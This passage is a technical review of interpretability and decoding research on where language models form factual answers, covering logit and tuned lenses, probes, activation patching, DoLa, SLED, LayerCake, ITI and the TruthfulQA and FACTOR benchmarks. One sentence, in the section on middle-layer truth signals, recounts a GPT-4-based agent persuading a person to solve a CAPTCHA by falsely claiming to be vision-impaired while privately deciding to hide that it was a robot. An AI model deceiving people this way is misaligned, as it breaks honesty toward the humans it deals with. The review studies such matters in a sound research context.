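# Where language models settle factual answers: middle-layer truth signals and late-layer sharpening

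## How a model's layers build an answer and how they are read

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one small piece at a time. It computes each piece by passing vectors, which are lists of numbers, through a stack of layers. The smallest model in the LLaMA family, used in many of the early experiments, has 32 layers, and the largest has 80. Two lines of research have looked for the layers where a factual answer forms, and they seem to have found different ones. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) illustrates a decoding method with a prompt that asks for the capital of Washington State. The answer is Olympia, but Seattle is the larger and better-known city. Seattle has a high probability at every layer, while Olympia gains probability in the later ones, so a rule that favors late gains picks Olympia. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues,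 2023) reports that simple classifiers could tell true answers from false ones in the early to middle layers, and that shifting the model's internal states along the directions the classifiers found made its answers more truthful. These results seem to conflict, because Olympia is still gaining on Seattle in layers after those where true and false answers can already be told apart. Much depends on what each team measured, and at which word.

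### From the prompt to the next word

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 50,257 of them. The model converts each token into a vector (1,600 numbers long in the largest GPT-2), and that vector starts the residual stream, the running vector at the token's position. Every layer computes an update from the stream and adds it back in:

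*h*ₗ₊₁ = *h*ₗ + *F*ₗ(*h*ₗ)

Here *h*ₗ is the stream as it enters layer *l*, and *F*ₗ is the update the layer computes from it. Each layer has many attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions to the current one, and a feed-forward block, which then transforms the result at each position separately. In the prompt "The capital of Washington State is", the information needed to predict the next word has to reach the position of the final word, "is", which we call the answer position.

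After the last layer, the output head gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, its logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities: it raises the constant *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the sum over all tokens. The ratio between two candidates therefore depends only on the difference between their logits, the margin:

*p*(Olympia) / *p*(Seattle) = *e*^(logit of Olympia − logit of Seattle)

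The two cities are equally probable at a margin of zero, and Olympia is about 2.7 times as probable as Seattle at a margin of 1. When the margin is close to zero, a small update from a late layer can flip the answer. Olympia's probability can also rise from one layer to the next even if its own logit doesn't increase, because a rival's logit fell.

Since each layer only adds, the final vector is the sum of the starting vector and all the updates. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers use this by passing one layer's update through the output head by itself to see which tokens it favours. The sum also makes "the layer where the model decides" an imprecise phrase, because what layer 12 adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it, and the output depends only on the total.

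### Lenses, probes and interventions

The logit lens is the simplest way to look at a model's intermediate predictions. It applies the output head to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, as if the remaining layers added nothing. *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) introduced the method on GPT-2. With depth, the predictions typically went from nonsense to shallow guesses (such as a word of the right part of speech) and then to better guesses, which were often close to the final prediction well before the last layer.

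The lens detects only what the layers have already put into the form that the output head expects, so an answer can be present in the model without appearing in the lens. In one of nostalgebraist's examples, the prompt used the phrase "when people say plasma" and then repeated it up to the last word. GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma", but the lens gave that word a low rank until the very last layers. Since the word was in the prompt, the model must have carried it along somewhere in the earlier layers.

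On some other models the method hardly works. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, ran it on a sample passage in GPT-Neo-2.7B and got nothing interpretable before layer 21. In two other models, BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top guess in more than half the layers was often the input token. The method was also heavily biased toward certain tokens. Averaged over many texts, its predictions in most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B diverged from the model's real output by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the outputs of a small and a large model from one family differed by 0.0068 bits.

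Belrose and colleagues trace part of the trouble to drift: different layers may represent the same content along different directions. Their tuned lens corrects for this with a small trained translation for each layer:

TunedLens(*h*ₗ) = LogitLens(*A*ₗ*h*ₗ + *b*ₗ)

The matrix *A*ₗ and the offset *b*ₗ are trained so that the lens's output matches the model's own final prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct. Suppose that by layer 15 the stream already holds "Olympia", but along a direction that the output head does not decode. The tuned lens can rotate that direction into one the head does decode, so it shows the answer at layer 15. The logit lens shows the answer only at the later layer where the model does the rotation itself. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) used the tuned lens in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* and found that correct one-token answers to factual prompts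 first appeared around layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 in Llama 3 8B, which each have 32 layers.

The tuned lens may place an answer at too early a layer. It is trained to predict the final output, and might do so from cues that predict the answer before the model has retrieved it. Belrose and colleagues tested for this by deleting the directions their lens relied on most, and found that these deletions also tended to have a disproportionately large effect on the model's own output. This is decent evidence that the lens and the model use similar features, but it does not show that the lens finds the right layer in every case. Anthropic's newer Jacobian lens addresses the same mismatch between early layers and the output head, with mixed results so far. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* describes a successful replication of the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, but in *J-Lens: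 a failed replication on GPT-2* the plain logit lens beat the Jacobian lens at every layer of GPT-2 small and at all but one layer of GPT-2 medium.

A probe does without the output vocabulary. Researchers run a set of labelled statements through the model, save the vectors at one layer, and fit a simple classifier to part of them, usually of the form

*p*(true) = sigmoid(*θ* · *h*)

where the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. They then test the classifier on the statements they held back. If it does well, *θ* is a truth direction for that layer and that kind of statement. Such a direction may have no effect on the logits of Olympia or Seattle, which is why a probe can succeed where both lenses show nothing. But it will use anything that separates the labels. If the false statements in the training set happen to be longer, a probe can score well by measuring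 length. And even when it has found something closer to truth, van Duijn and colleagues point to a "causal gap": information can be present in a layer without the model using it for its output.

To close that gap, researchers have to intervene by changing a state while the model runs and checking whether the answer changes. In activation patching, they copy a state from one run into another. Suppose Olympia has a probability of 0.6 after the Washington prompt and practically zero after the same prompt about Oregon. If copying the layer 20 state from the Washington run into the Oregon run raises Olympia to 0.45, the patch has recovered 0.45 / 0.6, or 75 per cent, of the difference. Gupta and colleagues used patching to check their lens. They copied states from a sentiment task, whose answers are "positive" and "negative", into an exam question with options A to D. The model still answered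 with a letter after patches in early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" after patches in later layers. The switch came at about the depth the tuned lens had indicated.

Steering, which Li and colleagues use, adds a chosen vector to the model's activations instead of inserting a copied state. If the output changes, later layers respond to that direction, but the model may not normally rely on it, since a large enough vector in many directions will change the output.

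### Three things called truth

Chuang and colleagues measure the probability of the correct next token at the answer position, before the model has produced an answer. For example, after "The capital of Washington State is", they measure how much probability goes to Olympia and how much to Seattle.

Li and colleagues' probes instead classify whether an already written statement is true. The team joins each question to a true or false answer and reads the model's states at the last token of the pair. The model need not have generated that answer or assigned it much probability.

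Users usually care whether the model's own answer is correct. Nobody can score the answer until the model has generated it, although researchers can use a probe at the answer position to try to predict the score in advance.

These quantities can differ without contradiction. Seattle may be the top candidate at the answer position, and one token later, with "Seattle" now in the text, the model's internal state may mark the sentence as false. In models of this type, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so nothing computed at "Seattle" can reach the position where the model chose it. A truth signal at the end of a statement can therefore influence only what follows.

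For LLaMA-7B, Li and colleagues report a well-known gap of 40 percentage points between the accuracy of their probe and the accuracy of the model's generated answers. They take it as a sign that the model holds information that does not reach the output, which may well be right. But the probe is scored on whether it classifies written statements correctly, while the model is scored on whether its own answers are correct. Random guessing gets about half of a balanced set of true-or-false labels right, and open-ended generation has no such floor, so some gap would be likely even if all the model's information reached the output.

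### TruthfulQA and FACTOR

Many of the scores in this debate come from *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021). *TruthfulQA* has 817 questions in 38 categories, written to draw out "imitative falsehoods", which are false answers that a model is likely to give because people often write them. For example, GPT-3's answer to "Can coughing effectively stop a heart attack?" was that it can help. The researchers tested an initial set of questions on the largest GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote 380 similar questions without testing them. The result is an unusual sample of factual questions because the popular answer is often wrong, so a method that only makes popular answers less likely could score higher on it.

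In the multiple-choice version the model writes nothing. Researchers compute the probability it gives to each of a set of reference answers, and derive three scores:

- MC1 pits one true answer against, typically, four or five false ones. The model gets the point if the true answer has the highest log-probability.
- MC2 is the share of probability that falls on the true answers, out of the total for all true and false ones.
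- MC3 also takes in all the true and false answers and averages over them. Chuang and colleagues used it to choose which layers to contrast.

The wording of TruthfulQA's reference answers reveals a good deal about which ones are true. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6 per cent on the multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The benchmark's creators responded in January 2025 with *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, which recommends a two-option format with answers of similar length and form. Models' scores on the old and new versions agreed closely, which suggests that the models had not been exploiting the flaw much. *Judging by the Cover* reports that even in the new format, a basic classifier can tell true answers from false ones using six surface features, such as word count and whether the answer opens with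 a negation. This problem is more serious for probes than for models, because a probe trained on these answers gets their labels directly and can learn to predict them from the wording.

In the generation version, the model writes an answer and a human or a specially trained model judges it. Lin and colleagues count an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting anything false, so "No comment" always counts as truthful. The main score is therefore truthfulness multiplied by informativeness. In tests by Chuang and colleagues, 62.5 per cent of the ordinary LLaMA-33B's answers were truthful, but it declined to answer 38.1 per cent of the questions, and its combined score was only 31.7 per cent.

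The same 817 questions are used to test all three kinds of truth, so "better on TruthfulQA" can refer to any of them. The multiple-choice scores are computed by adding up token probabilities over whole answers, while the generation score rates the answers the model writes. Li and colleagues split the benchmark into 5,918 labelled question-answer pairs to train probes on written statements.

To build the FACTOR benchmark, Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models*, took passages from Wikipedia (2,994 examples), news reports (1,036) and expert answers (236). They kept one true sentence from each passage as the correct continuation and had a language model write three false variants with small edits. One variant changes the year a man became Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu from 1985 to 1987. The model under test gets the point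 if the true sentence has the highest mean log-probability per token. Random guessing would score 25 per cent, and the best models in the original tests reached 58 per cent on Wikipedia and 68 per cent on news. Errors like the 1987 date are not common beliefs, so a decoding method that gains on FACTOR is not just pushing down popular misconceptions. However, the gains are harder to trace to a single word because the score averages over a whole sentence, and most of the tokens are the same in all four versions.

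## The case that facts sharpen in the late layers

Chuang and colleagues based DoLa on the view that a model's earlier layers mostly determine what sort of word fits the sentence, while its later layers add the facts that single out one word of that sort. Seattle fits the grammar and topic of the prompt about Washington State, but choosing Olympia requires a fact that only the later layers supply. Subtracting the early prediction from the final one should therefore remove most of Seattle's advantage and little of Olympia's.

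Earlier work on BERT, a Google model from 2018, gave them some grounds for this. Researchers had found information about grammar in its early layers, information about meaning in its later ones, and neurons tied to particular facts in the topmost layers. Chuang and colleagues also suggest that a model may get a fact wrong even after learning it because training pushes the model to leave some probability on anything that resembles its training text, including fluent sentences that contradict what it has learned. DoLa is meant to recover facts the model has learned but gets wrong for this reason. It cannot supply a fact the model never learned or correct one it learned wrongly.

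### How DoLa picks a token

At each step, DoLa applies the output head to several intermediate layers, just as the logit lens does. Layer *j* gives the distribution

*q*ⱼ(*x*) = softmax(*φ*(*h*ⱼ))ₓ

where *φ* is the output head and *x* is a token. The final layer gives the model's ordinary prediction, *p*(*x*).

DoLa then needs a premature layer to subtract. It takes the candidate layer with the largest Jensen-Shannon divergence from the final layer, which is a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

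JSD(*p*, *q*ⱼ) = ½ Σ *p*(*x*) log[*p*(*x*) / *a*(*x*)] + ½ Σ *q*ⱼ(*x*) log[*q*ⱼ(*x*) / *a*(*x*)]

Here *a*(*x*) is the average of *p*(*x*) and *q*ⱼ(*x*), and the sums run over the whole vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and reaches its maximum when no token has any probability in both. Chuang and colleagues reason that if a layer's distribution is far from the final layer's, the model changed its prediction a lot after that layer, and so had more chance to add a fact missing at that layer. DoLa chooses the layer again for every token.

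With *m* as the premature layer, each token gets the score

score(*x*) = log[*p*(*x*) / *q*ₘ(*x*)]

and a softmax over the scores gives the new probabilities.

Suppose, for illustration, that the final layer gives Seattle a probability of 0.50 and Olympia 0.35, and the premature layer gave them 0.45 and 0.05. Ordinary decoding would answer Seattle. The log ratios of final to premature probability are about 0.11 for Seattle and 1.95 for Olympia, so a softmax over these two tokens gives Olympia about 86 per cent.

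The softmax undoes the logarithm, so each token's share is proportional to its growth factor, regardless of how probable it was in the final layer. Olympia's probability grew sevenfold and Seattle's by a factor of 1.11, so Olympia's share is 7 / (7 + 1.11), or 0.86. This rule would work badly by itself, because a nonsense token that went from one in a billion to one in a million would have grown a thousandfold and would beat both cities.

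To prevent this, DoLa considers only tokens that the final layer already finds plausible:

*p*(*x*) ≥ *α* · (highest probability of any token), with *α* = 0.1

DoLa considers only tokens with at least a tenth of the highest probability, which is 0.50 in the example, so a token needs at least 0.05. Chuang and colleagues took this constraint from an earlier method that contrasts a large model with a small one. It also keeps DoLa from replacing easy words. If a word's probability rises only from 0.94 in the premature layer to 0.95 in the final layer, another word's probability could easily grow by a larger factor. But the other word would need a probability of at least 0.095 to be considered, and only 0.05 is left. In general, DoLa cannot change the model's first choice if its probability is above about 0.91.

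Between those limits, the formula depends on the premise that late gains go to true answers, because it has no way to separate a true late gain from a false one. Suppose the example included a third city, Spokane, whose probability rose from 0.001 to 0.06. Spokane would pass the threshold and, having grown sixtyfold, would take about 88 per cent of the new probability, although it is wrong and the final layer ranked it well below the other two cities.

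Chuang and colleagues also limit which layers can serve as the premature layer. They divide the model into two to four blocks of layers, use validation questions to choose one block for each task, and consider only the even-numbered layers in that block. With this method, decoding took only 1 to 8 per cent longer on the LLaMA models.

### What changes in the last layers

The premise came from an example in which LLaMA-7B answered a question about the first Nigerian to win the Nobel Prize. When the model was about to produce "Wole Soyinka" or "1986", the intermediate predictions still differed sharply from the final one in the highest layers. For words such as "was" and "the", and for phrases it could copy from the question, such as "Nobel Prize", they differed very little from the middle layers on. The model seemed to settle the easy words by the middle layers, while its predictions for the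 name and the date were still changing near the end.

Chuang and colleagues ran a larger test on about 3,250 examples from CoNLL-2003, a dataset of texts with the names of people, places and organisations marked. For each token, they found the even-numbered layer whose prediction differed most from the final one. When the next token belonged to a name, this layer was between 20 and 30 in about 59 per cent of cases, compared with 22 per cent for other tokens. It was layer 30 for 25 per cent of the name tokens. In those cases, the prediction just below the top of the model was further from the final output than a prediction made directly from the word embedding, before any layer had run. For tokens outside names, the prediction from the word embedding differed most from the final one 76 per cent of the time, as one would expect if predictions simply improved with depth.

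This is good evidence that the last third of LLaMA-7B does more processing on names than on ordinary words. The logit lens can give misleading results for a layer that stores its content along unfamiliar directions, but that should affect both kinds of token, so it does not easily explain the gap between 59 and 22 per cent. Chuang and colleagues point out that the labels are a little noisy because they fed the model existing text, so the model may have predicted an ordinary word where a name came next, or the reverse.

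But the Jensen-Shannon divergence is just as large when the last layers move probability from a right name to a wrong one as when they do the opposite. The test did not record which name gained probability, so it supports the claim that predictions of names still change late in the model but leaves open whether those changes favour the truth. The case for DoLa relied on its benchmark scores to show that they do.

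### The results on the first LLaMA models

Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa on all four sizes of the original LLaMA, a leading open model family in 2023 that is now mainly of historical interest. The table gives percentages for ordinary decoding, then for DoLa. The first column of scores shows the combined truthfulness and informativeness of the models' written answers to TruthfulQA.

| Model | Written answers | MC1 | MC2 | FACTOR, Wikipedia | FACTOR, news |
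|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 26.9 → 40.8 | 25.6 → 32.2 | 40.6 → 63.8 | 58.6 → 62.2 | 58.3 → 62.0 |
| LLaMA-13B | 32.4 → 44.6 | 28.3 → 28.9 | 43.3 → 64.9 | 62.6 → 66.2 | 61.1 → 62.5 |
| LLaMA-33B | 31.7 → 49.1 | 31.7 → 30.5 | 49.5 → 62.3 | 69.5 → 70.3 | 63.8 → 65.4 |
| LLaMA-65B | 34.8 → 49.2 | 30.8 → 31.1 | 46.9 → 64.6 | 72.2 → 72.4 | 63.6 → 66.2 |

The gains of 12 to 17 points in written answers made DoLa well known. It needed no training or labelled examples, and on LLaMA-7B it came within three points of ITI, which uses both. Some of the individual corrections look like the Olympia case. Asked when the Declaration of Independence was officially signed, LLaMA-33B gave the popular date, 4 July 1776, but with DoLa it answered 2 August. DoLa also stopped the model from repeating the common false belief that one must wait 24 hours before reporting a missing person.

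The combined score can also rise because a model declines fewer questions, as happened with LLaMA-33B. With DoLa, it declined to answer 8 per cent of the questions instead of 38, so its share of informative answers rose from 69.0 to 92.4 per cent, while its share of truthful answers fell from 62.5 to 56.4 per cent. For example, when asked about the effects of red shoes, it had replied "I have no comment" without DoLa, but with DoLa it said that red shoes make it harder to hide, which counts as false. LLaMA-33B had the largest gain in combined score of the four model sizes, even though it became less truthful. In the other three sizes, truthfulness rose by 4 to 12 points.

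The multiple-choice results are also uneven. MC2 rose by 13 to 23 points in every model, but MC1 barely moved in the three larger ones. If DoLa regularly lifted the true answer above the popular false one, both scores should have risen. Chuang and colleagues attribute the difference to MC1 being a winner-takes-all score, which makes it more sensitive to fluctuations. That may explain a dip in one model, but it is a weaker explanation for why MC1 barely changed in three.

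The gains on FACTOR were smaller, between 0.2 and 4 points. DoLa also raised most of the models' scores on two reasoning benchmarks, StrategyQA (general-knowledge questions that take several steps to answer) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). LLaMA-65B went from 70.5 to 72.9 per cent on StrategyQA and from 51.2 to 54.0 per cent on GSM8K.

On TruthfulQA, the block of layers that did best on the validation questions was always the highest, layers 60 to 79 in the 80-layer model. On FACTOR and the reasoning tasks it was always the lowest, the first 20 layers in the same model. Chuang and colleagues explain this by the length of the text. TruthfulQA's answers are short and depend on a few factual words, so contrasting with a late layer helps, while FACTOR scores whole sentences in which most tokens are easy. This explanation is plausible, but a contrast between layer 10 and layer 80 favors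 any token that gained probability anywhere in the upper seven-eighths of the model. It would work equally well if the fact had emerged at layer 35, so only the TruthfulQA results bear directly on the claim that facts sharpen late.

### Extending the trend past the last layer

If true answers gain probability relative to false ones as depth increases, that gain may still be incomplete at the final layer. Das, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy Guided Extrapolative Decoding to Improve Factuality in Large Language Models*, pointed out that layer-contrast methods usually treat the final layer as the most reliable one and choose the layer to subtract by comparing it with the final layer. They instead extrapolate the probabilities of critical tokens beyond the last layer and use the result in the contrast. They choose the layer to subtract using entropy, which is high when a layer spreads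 its probability over many tokens and low when it concentrates it on a few.

*DeLTa* (He, Takase and colleagues, 2025) fits a linear regression to the path of the logits from lower to higher layers and uses the trend to adjust the next-token probabilities. In the invented example above, Seattle finishes 0.36 ahead of Olympia. If Olympia had been closing the gap by 0.2 per layer, a straight line would put it ahead two layers past the end of the model. The method's best gains over the baseline were 4.9 per cent on TruthfulQA, 8.1 per cent on StrategyQA and 7.3 per cent on GSM8K.

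These extrapolation methods rely most fully on the late-sharpening view, since they work only if the late layers move toward the right answer and further change would continue in that direction. They are also more exposed to the view's weakness, because they boost a false answer that is gaining in the late layers just as much as a true one.

### Choosing the premature layer by attention

Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026), in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, kept DoLa's score and threshold and changed only how the method finds the layer to subtract. Their idea is that the words a layer attends to may reveal what stage the computation has reached. They tried three rules:

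- Attention-JSD takes the layer whose attention pattern differs most from that of the final layer.
- Attention-Entropy-Max takes the layer that spreads its attention most widely over the earlier tokens.
- Attention-Entropy-Min takes the layer that concentrates its attention on the fewest tokens.

On LLaMA-7B, the third rule, Attention-Entropy-Min, did much better than DoLa on two of the three multiple-choice scores. MC2 was 40.4 per cent with ordinary decoding, 56.5 with DoLa in the paper's rerun, and 62.8 with Attention-Entropy-Min. The corresponding MC3 scores were 20.6, 30.5 and 36.5. DoLa was slightly ahead on MC1, at 34.6 against 33.4.

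They also recorded which layers each rule picked. DoLa is supposed to choose a layer to suit each token, but on TruthfulQA it picked layer 16, the shallowest one allowed, in more than 80 per cent of cases, so it was mostly contrasting the middle of the model with the end. Attention-Entropy-Min picked mostly from layers 22 to 30, so its contrast mainly covered changes near the top, and this narrower contrast worked better on this model. Of the results on layer selection, this one fits the late-sharpening view best.

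It did not carry over well to newer models. On Mistral-7B, all four methods had an MC2 between 56.3 and 56.4 per cent, compared with 48.0 for ordinary decoding. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, they scored between 57.4 and 57.5, compared with 49.1. In both models, the candidate layers chosen by validation were the upper half for Attention-JSD and the lower half for DoLa, yet subtracting a late layer and subtracting an early one led to almost the same score. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the gain comes from isolating a particular stage at which facts enter.

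On FACTOR, the attention rules and DoLa usually scored within a point or two of each other. All of them scored 1 to 2 points below ordinary decoding on the Wikipedia part with LLaMA-65B, and far below it on both parts with the small Gemma-2-2B. Sakai and colleagues measured only multiple-choice scores, so we don't know whether their rules improve the answers a model writes.

### SLED and the use of every layer

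DoLa discards what every layer but two would have predicted. Self Logits Evolution Decoding, which Zhang, Juan and colleagues (2024), in *SLED*, developed at Duke University and Google, contrasts the final layer with the early layers together. The differences serve to estimate a "latent" distribution, meaning the prediction that the model's internal knowledge seems to support. SLED then moves the final logits a small step towards it instead of replacing them, because the estimate may be wrong. The step is like one step of gradient descent on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, another measure of the distance between distributions. In its simplest form it amounts to

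new logit(*x*) = old logit(*x*) − *α* · [*p*(*x*) − *p*latent(*x*)]

where *α* is now the size of the step. Take the two cities again, with final probabilities of 0.50 for Seattle and 0.35 for Olympia, and suppose that the latent distribution gives them 0.30 and 0.60. With *α* = 1, Seattle's logit falls by 0.20 and Olympia's rises by 0.25. Seattle's lead of 0.36 turns into a deficit of 0.09, and the answer flips, but only just. DoLa would have given Olympia 86 per cent. SLED's correction is gentler, and a confident final layer can withstand it.

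The estimate relies on an assumption close to DoLa's, that the model's predictions move towards the truth with depth. If they do, the change from any early layer to the final one should point roughly in the right direction, and combining many such changes should give a steadier estimate than using one.

Google's later account, *Making LLMs more accurate by using all of their layers* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), describes SLED rather differently, as a weighted average of the predictions of all layers. Its main example is an arithmetic problem that the middle of the model gets right and the end gets wrong. Six toys cost 10 tokens each, with 10 per cent off for buying four or more. After writing "6 x 10", the model tends to follow the usual pattern and continue with "=", which leaves out the discount. Many of the intermediate layers predict "x" instead, which leads to "6 x 10 x 0.9 = 54". DoLa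 could make this error worse, because if it subtracted one of the layers that favoured "x", it would penalise "x" for becoming less likely by the final layer.

The two accounts are compatible if the final layer is better on average but worse on some tokens, particularly where a familiar pattern competes with the details of the question. If so, a rule that always favors tokens that gain probability in the late layers will do harm in those cases.

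Zhang and colleagues tested SLED on LLaMA 2, LLaMA 3 and Gemma models with 2 to 70 billion parameters and report accuracy up to 20 per cent better than with existing decoding methods. They also combined SLED with ITI and three other methods, and it added 1 to 12 per cent across four LLaMA 2 models. Rashtchian and Juan report gains of up to 16 per cent on two difficult datasets for newer models, including Gemma 3 and OpenAI's open GPT-OSS, with decoding about 4 per cent slower than with DoLa. These figures are the best cases, and a competing team later found much smaller gains.

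### LayerCake and damage to the middle layers

That team was Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LayerCake*. They kept the idea of subtracting a worse prediction from a better one but got the worse prediction from a different place. LayerCake runs the model a second time with part of its attention blocked and subtracts the damaged model's final output:

score(*x*) = (1 + *α*) log *p*normal(*x*) − log *p*damaged(*x*)

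Both predictions come from the last layer, so the method does not need to read an intermediate layer through the output head or assume that true answers gain probability in the late layers. It does assume that specific layers serve specific functions. Wu and colleagues measured which words of a TruthfulQA question LLaMA-2-7B attended to as it began its answer. In layers 0 to 4, most of the attention went to punctuation and the start-of-text marker. In layers 5 to 16, it shifted to content words such as "popular", "sport" and "Japan". It moved away from them in layers 17 to 27 and partly returned in the last four layers.

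LayerCake blocks attention to punctuation in the first of these ranges, blocks attention to content words in the second, and averages the two contrasts. The blocking is useful because it can produce the kind of stereotyped answer that a truthful decoder should make less likely. For example, when asked for the most popular sport in Japan, the intact model answered baseball, while the model with blocked attention answered sumo.

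With this contrast, MC1 on LLaMA-2-7B rose from 34.2 to 37.7 per cent, and accuracy on FACTOR's 236 expert passages rose from 63.6 to 67.4. On LLaMA-3-8B, MC1 rose from 34.7 to 40.1 and FACTOR accuracy from 67.0 to 75.0. Wu and colleagues ran the older methods on the same models. SLED raised MC1 by about a point or less and lowered FACTOR accuracy by 3 to 11 points. DoLa lowered MC1 in all three models they tried and lowered FACTOR accuracy by 11 to 23 points. Wu and colleagues had less reason to tune the older methods than their own. The sample of 236 passages is also small, but losses this large are hard to attribute to chance.

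Wu and colleagues also tested the damage at other depths. Blocking content words in layers 5 to 16 gave the MC1 score of 37.7. Blocking them in layers 28 to 31 gave 29.2, well below ordinary decoding, so the errors worth subtracting came from disrupting the middle layers rather than the last ones. This is limited evidence about where facts are, since a damaged prediction can be a poor contrast for many reasons, and Wu and colleagues chose the layer ranges using attention on the same benchmark they used to compare them. The full method did improve results on other benchmarks, for example from 41.1 to 51.1 per cent on TriviaQA.

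## The case that truthfulness sits in the middle layers

LayerCake got its most useful errors by disrupting the middle layers, which other researchers had already singled out by reading their activations. They hold that a model represents whether a statement is true partway through its layers, even when it goes on to write something false. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) cites an extreme case from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, in which an agent built on the model got a person to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming to be vision-impaired, after writing in its private notes that it should not reveal that it was a robot. On this view, some ordinary factual errors are similar in that the model contains the information needed to reject a false answer, but that information has too little effect on what it writes. The remedy would be to strengthen the signal in the layers where it is clear.

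In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest why a system trained to predict the next word might represent truth. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones, a model that can tell which kind of text it is reading will predict the rest better. They trained a one-layer toy model on text with this pattern. It memorised individual facts within a few steps, then, over a much longer period, learned to separate true from false along a direction in its internal representations, which reduced its prediction errors. Tests on pretrained models supported the idea. It would explain why a truth signal forms once a statement is complete, when it can help predict what follows, but not why the model would use that signal while it is still choosing an answer.

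### How ITI finds and uses its directions

Li and colleagues looked for the truth signal in individual attention heads. LLaMA-7B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, or 1,024 in total. They trained a separate linear probe on each head's output, using four-fifths of the labelled question-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, and tested it on the rest.

Many of the probes did no better than chance. The best one, which read a single head in layer 14, classified 83.3 per cent of the test pairs correctly. Most of the information about truthfulness was in the early to middle layers. A linear probe that read all 1,024 heads together reached 84.4 per cent, only 1.1 points more than the best single-head probe. The team decided to intervene because of the 40-point gap in accuracy between the probes and the model's written answers.

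ITI ranks the heads by probe accuracy and selects the best *K*. At every token the model generates, it shifts the output *z* of each selected head:

*z* → *z* + *α* · *σ* · *θ*

Here *θ* is the head's truth direction, scaled to length 1, *σ* is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along that direction, and *α* is the strength of the intervention. After trying a range of values, the team chose 48 heads and *α* = 15. If a head's outputs have a standard deviation of 0.2 along its direction, ITI shifts them by 15 × 0.2 = 3.

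A push of fifteen standard deviations is less drastic than it sounds, because each head contributes only a small part of what its layer adds to the residual stream. The direction of the push matters much more than its size. When the team pushed the heads 20 standard deviations along random directions, LLaMA-7B's combined score for truthfulness and informativeness rose only from 30.5 to 31.2 per cent.

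There were two obvious candidates for *θ*. One is the direction of the probe's own weights, which separates true from false answers best. The other is the difference between two averages:

*θ* ∝ mean of *z* over true answers − mean of *z* over false answers

The direction a probe learns can differ considerably from the difference between the average activations for true and false statements. Suppose a head represents truth along one direction and topic along another, and the two are not at right angles. A probe trained to separate true from false will tilt its direction to reduce the effect of topic on its classifications, so it no longer matches the direction along which truth varies. The difference between the averages has no such tilt. On LLaMA-7B, steering along the probe's weights raised the combined score from 30.5 to 34.8 per cent, while steering along the mean difference raised it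 to 42.3 per cent. Li and colleagues concluded that the direction most correlated with truth may not be the one that causes truthful text.

ITI adds the same vector for every question, and one could build it permanently into the model's weights, so it cannot supply a fact such as Olympia being the capital of Washington State. It can only change what the later layers do with information already in the model, or give the model a general tendency, such as a bias against popular claims. Some of the published answers would fit either explanation. For example, ITI changed the model's answer about what happens if you smash a mirror from seven years of bad luck to the pieces breaking. Of 22 questions on superstitions, ITI changed eight answers from false to true and none from true to false. It did less well on the weather, where 10 of 17 answers stayed false. In one of them, ITI changed the claim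 that it never stops raining in the rain forest to the claim that it never stops raining in the desert.

Tests on other benchmarks suggest that ITI does more than make a model reject popular beliefs. Li and colleagues reused the directions from TruthfulQA and had LLaMA-7B choose between the true answer and a plausible false one written by GPT-4. Its accuracy rose from 46.6 to 51.3 per cent on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, and from 89.6 to 91.1 per cent on TriviaQA. These gains are small, but a general tendency to reject popular beliefs would not obviously produce them.

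ITI's best-known result comes from an older model, Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions. ITI raised Alpaca's combined score on TruthfulQA from 32.5 to 65.1 per cent. On the original LLaMA-7B, when each method could use only 5 per cent of the questions, ITI scored 43.5 per cent, while the simpler method of putting example questions and answers in the prompt scored 49.5. Using both gave 51.4.

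Steering also makes the model less helpful. As the strength increases, the model answers "I have no comment" more often, and the combined score rises at first and then falls. In Vicuna, another model based on LLaMA, ITI raised the share of truthful answers from 55.6 to 88.6 per cent but the combined score only from 51.5 to 74.0, which implies that the share of informative answers fell from about 93 to 84 per cent. Li and colleagues leave the choice of strength to the user, since someone who is very worried about false answers may accept more refusals. Later methods have reduced this loss of helpfulness. The method in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) raised Llama-3-8B's combined score by about 17 per cent while more than 96 per cent of its answers remained informative.

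### Truth directions in simple statements

A truth signal is hard to find with TruthfulQA because many people believe its false answers and its wording is inconsistent. Marks and Tegmark used much plainer statements about which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means, or which of two numbers is larger. They also wrote negated versions, such as "The city of Paris is not in France", and versions that combined statements.

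To find out where to look, they used activation patching on LLaMA-2-13B. The prompt gave two statements about cities, each labelled TRUE or FALSE, and then asked for the label of a third: "The city of Chicago is in Canada." Replacing "Chicago" with "Toronto" makes the statement true. Marks and Tegmark patched states from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one layer and token position at a time, and measured how far each patch moved the model towards answering TRUE:

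log *p*(TRUE) − log *p*(FALSE)

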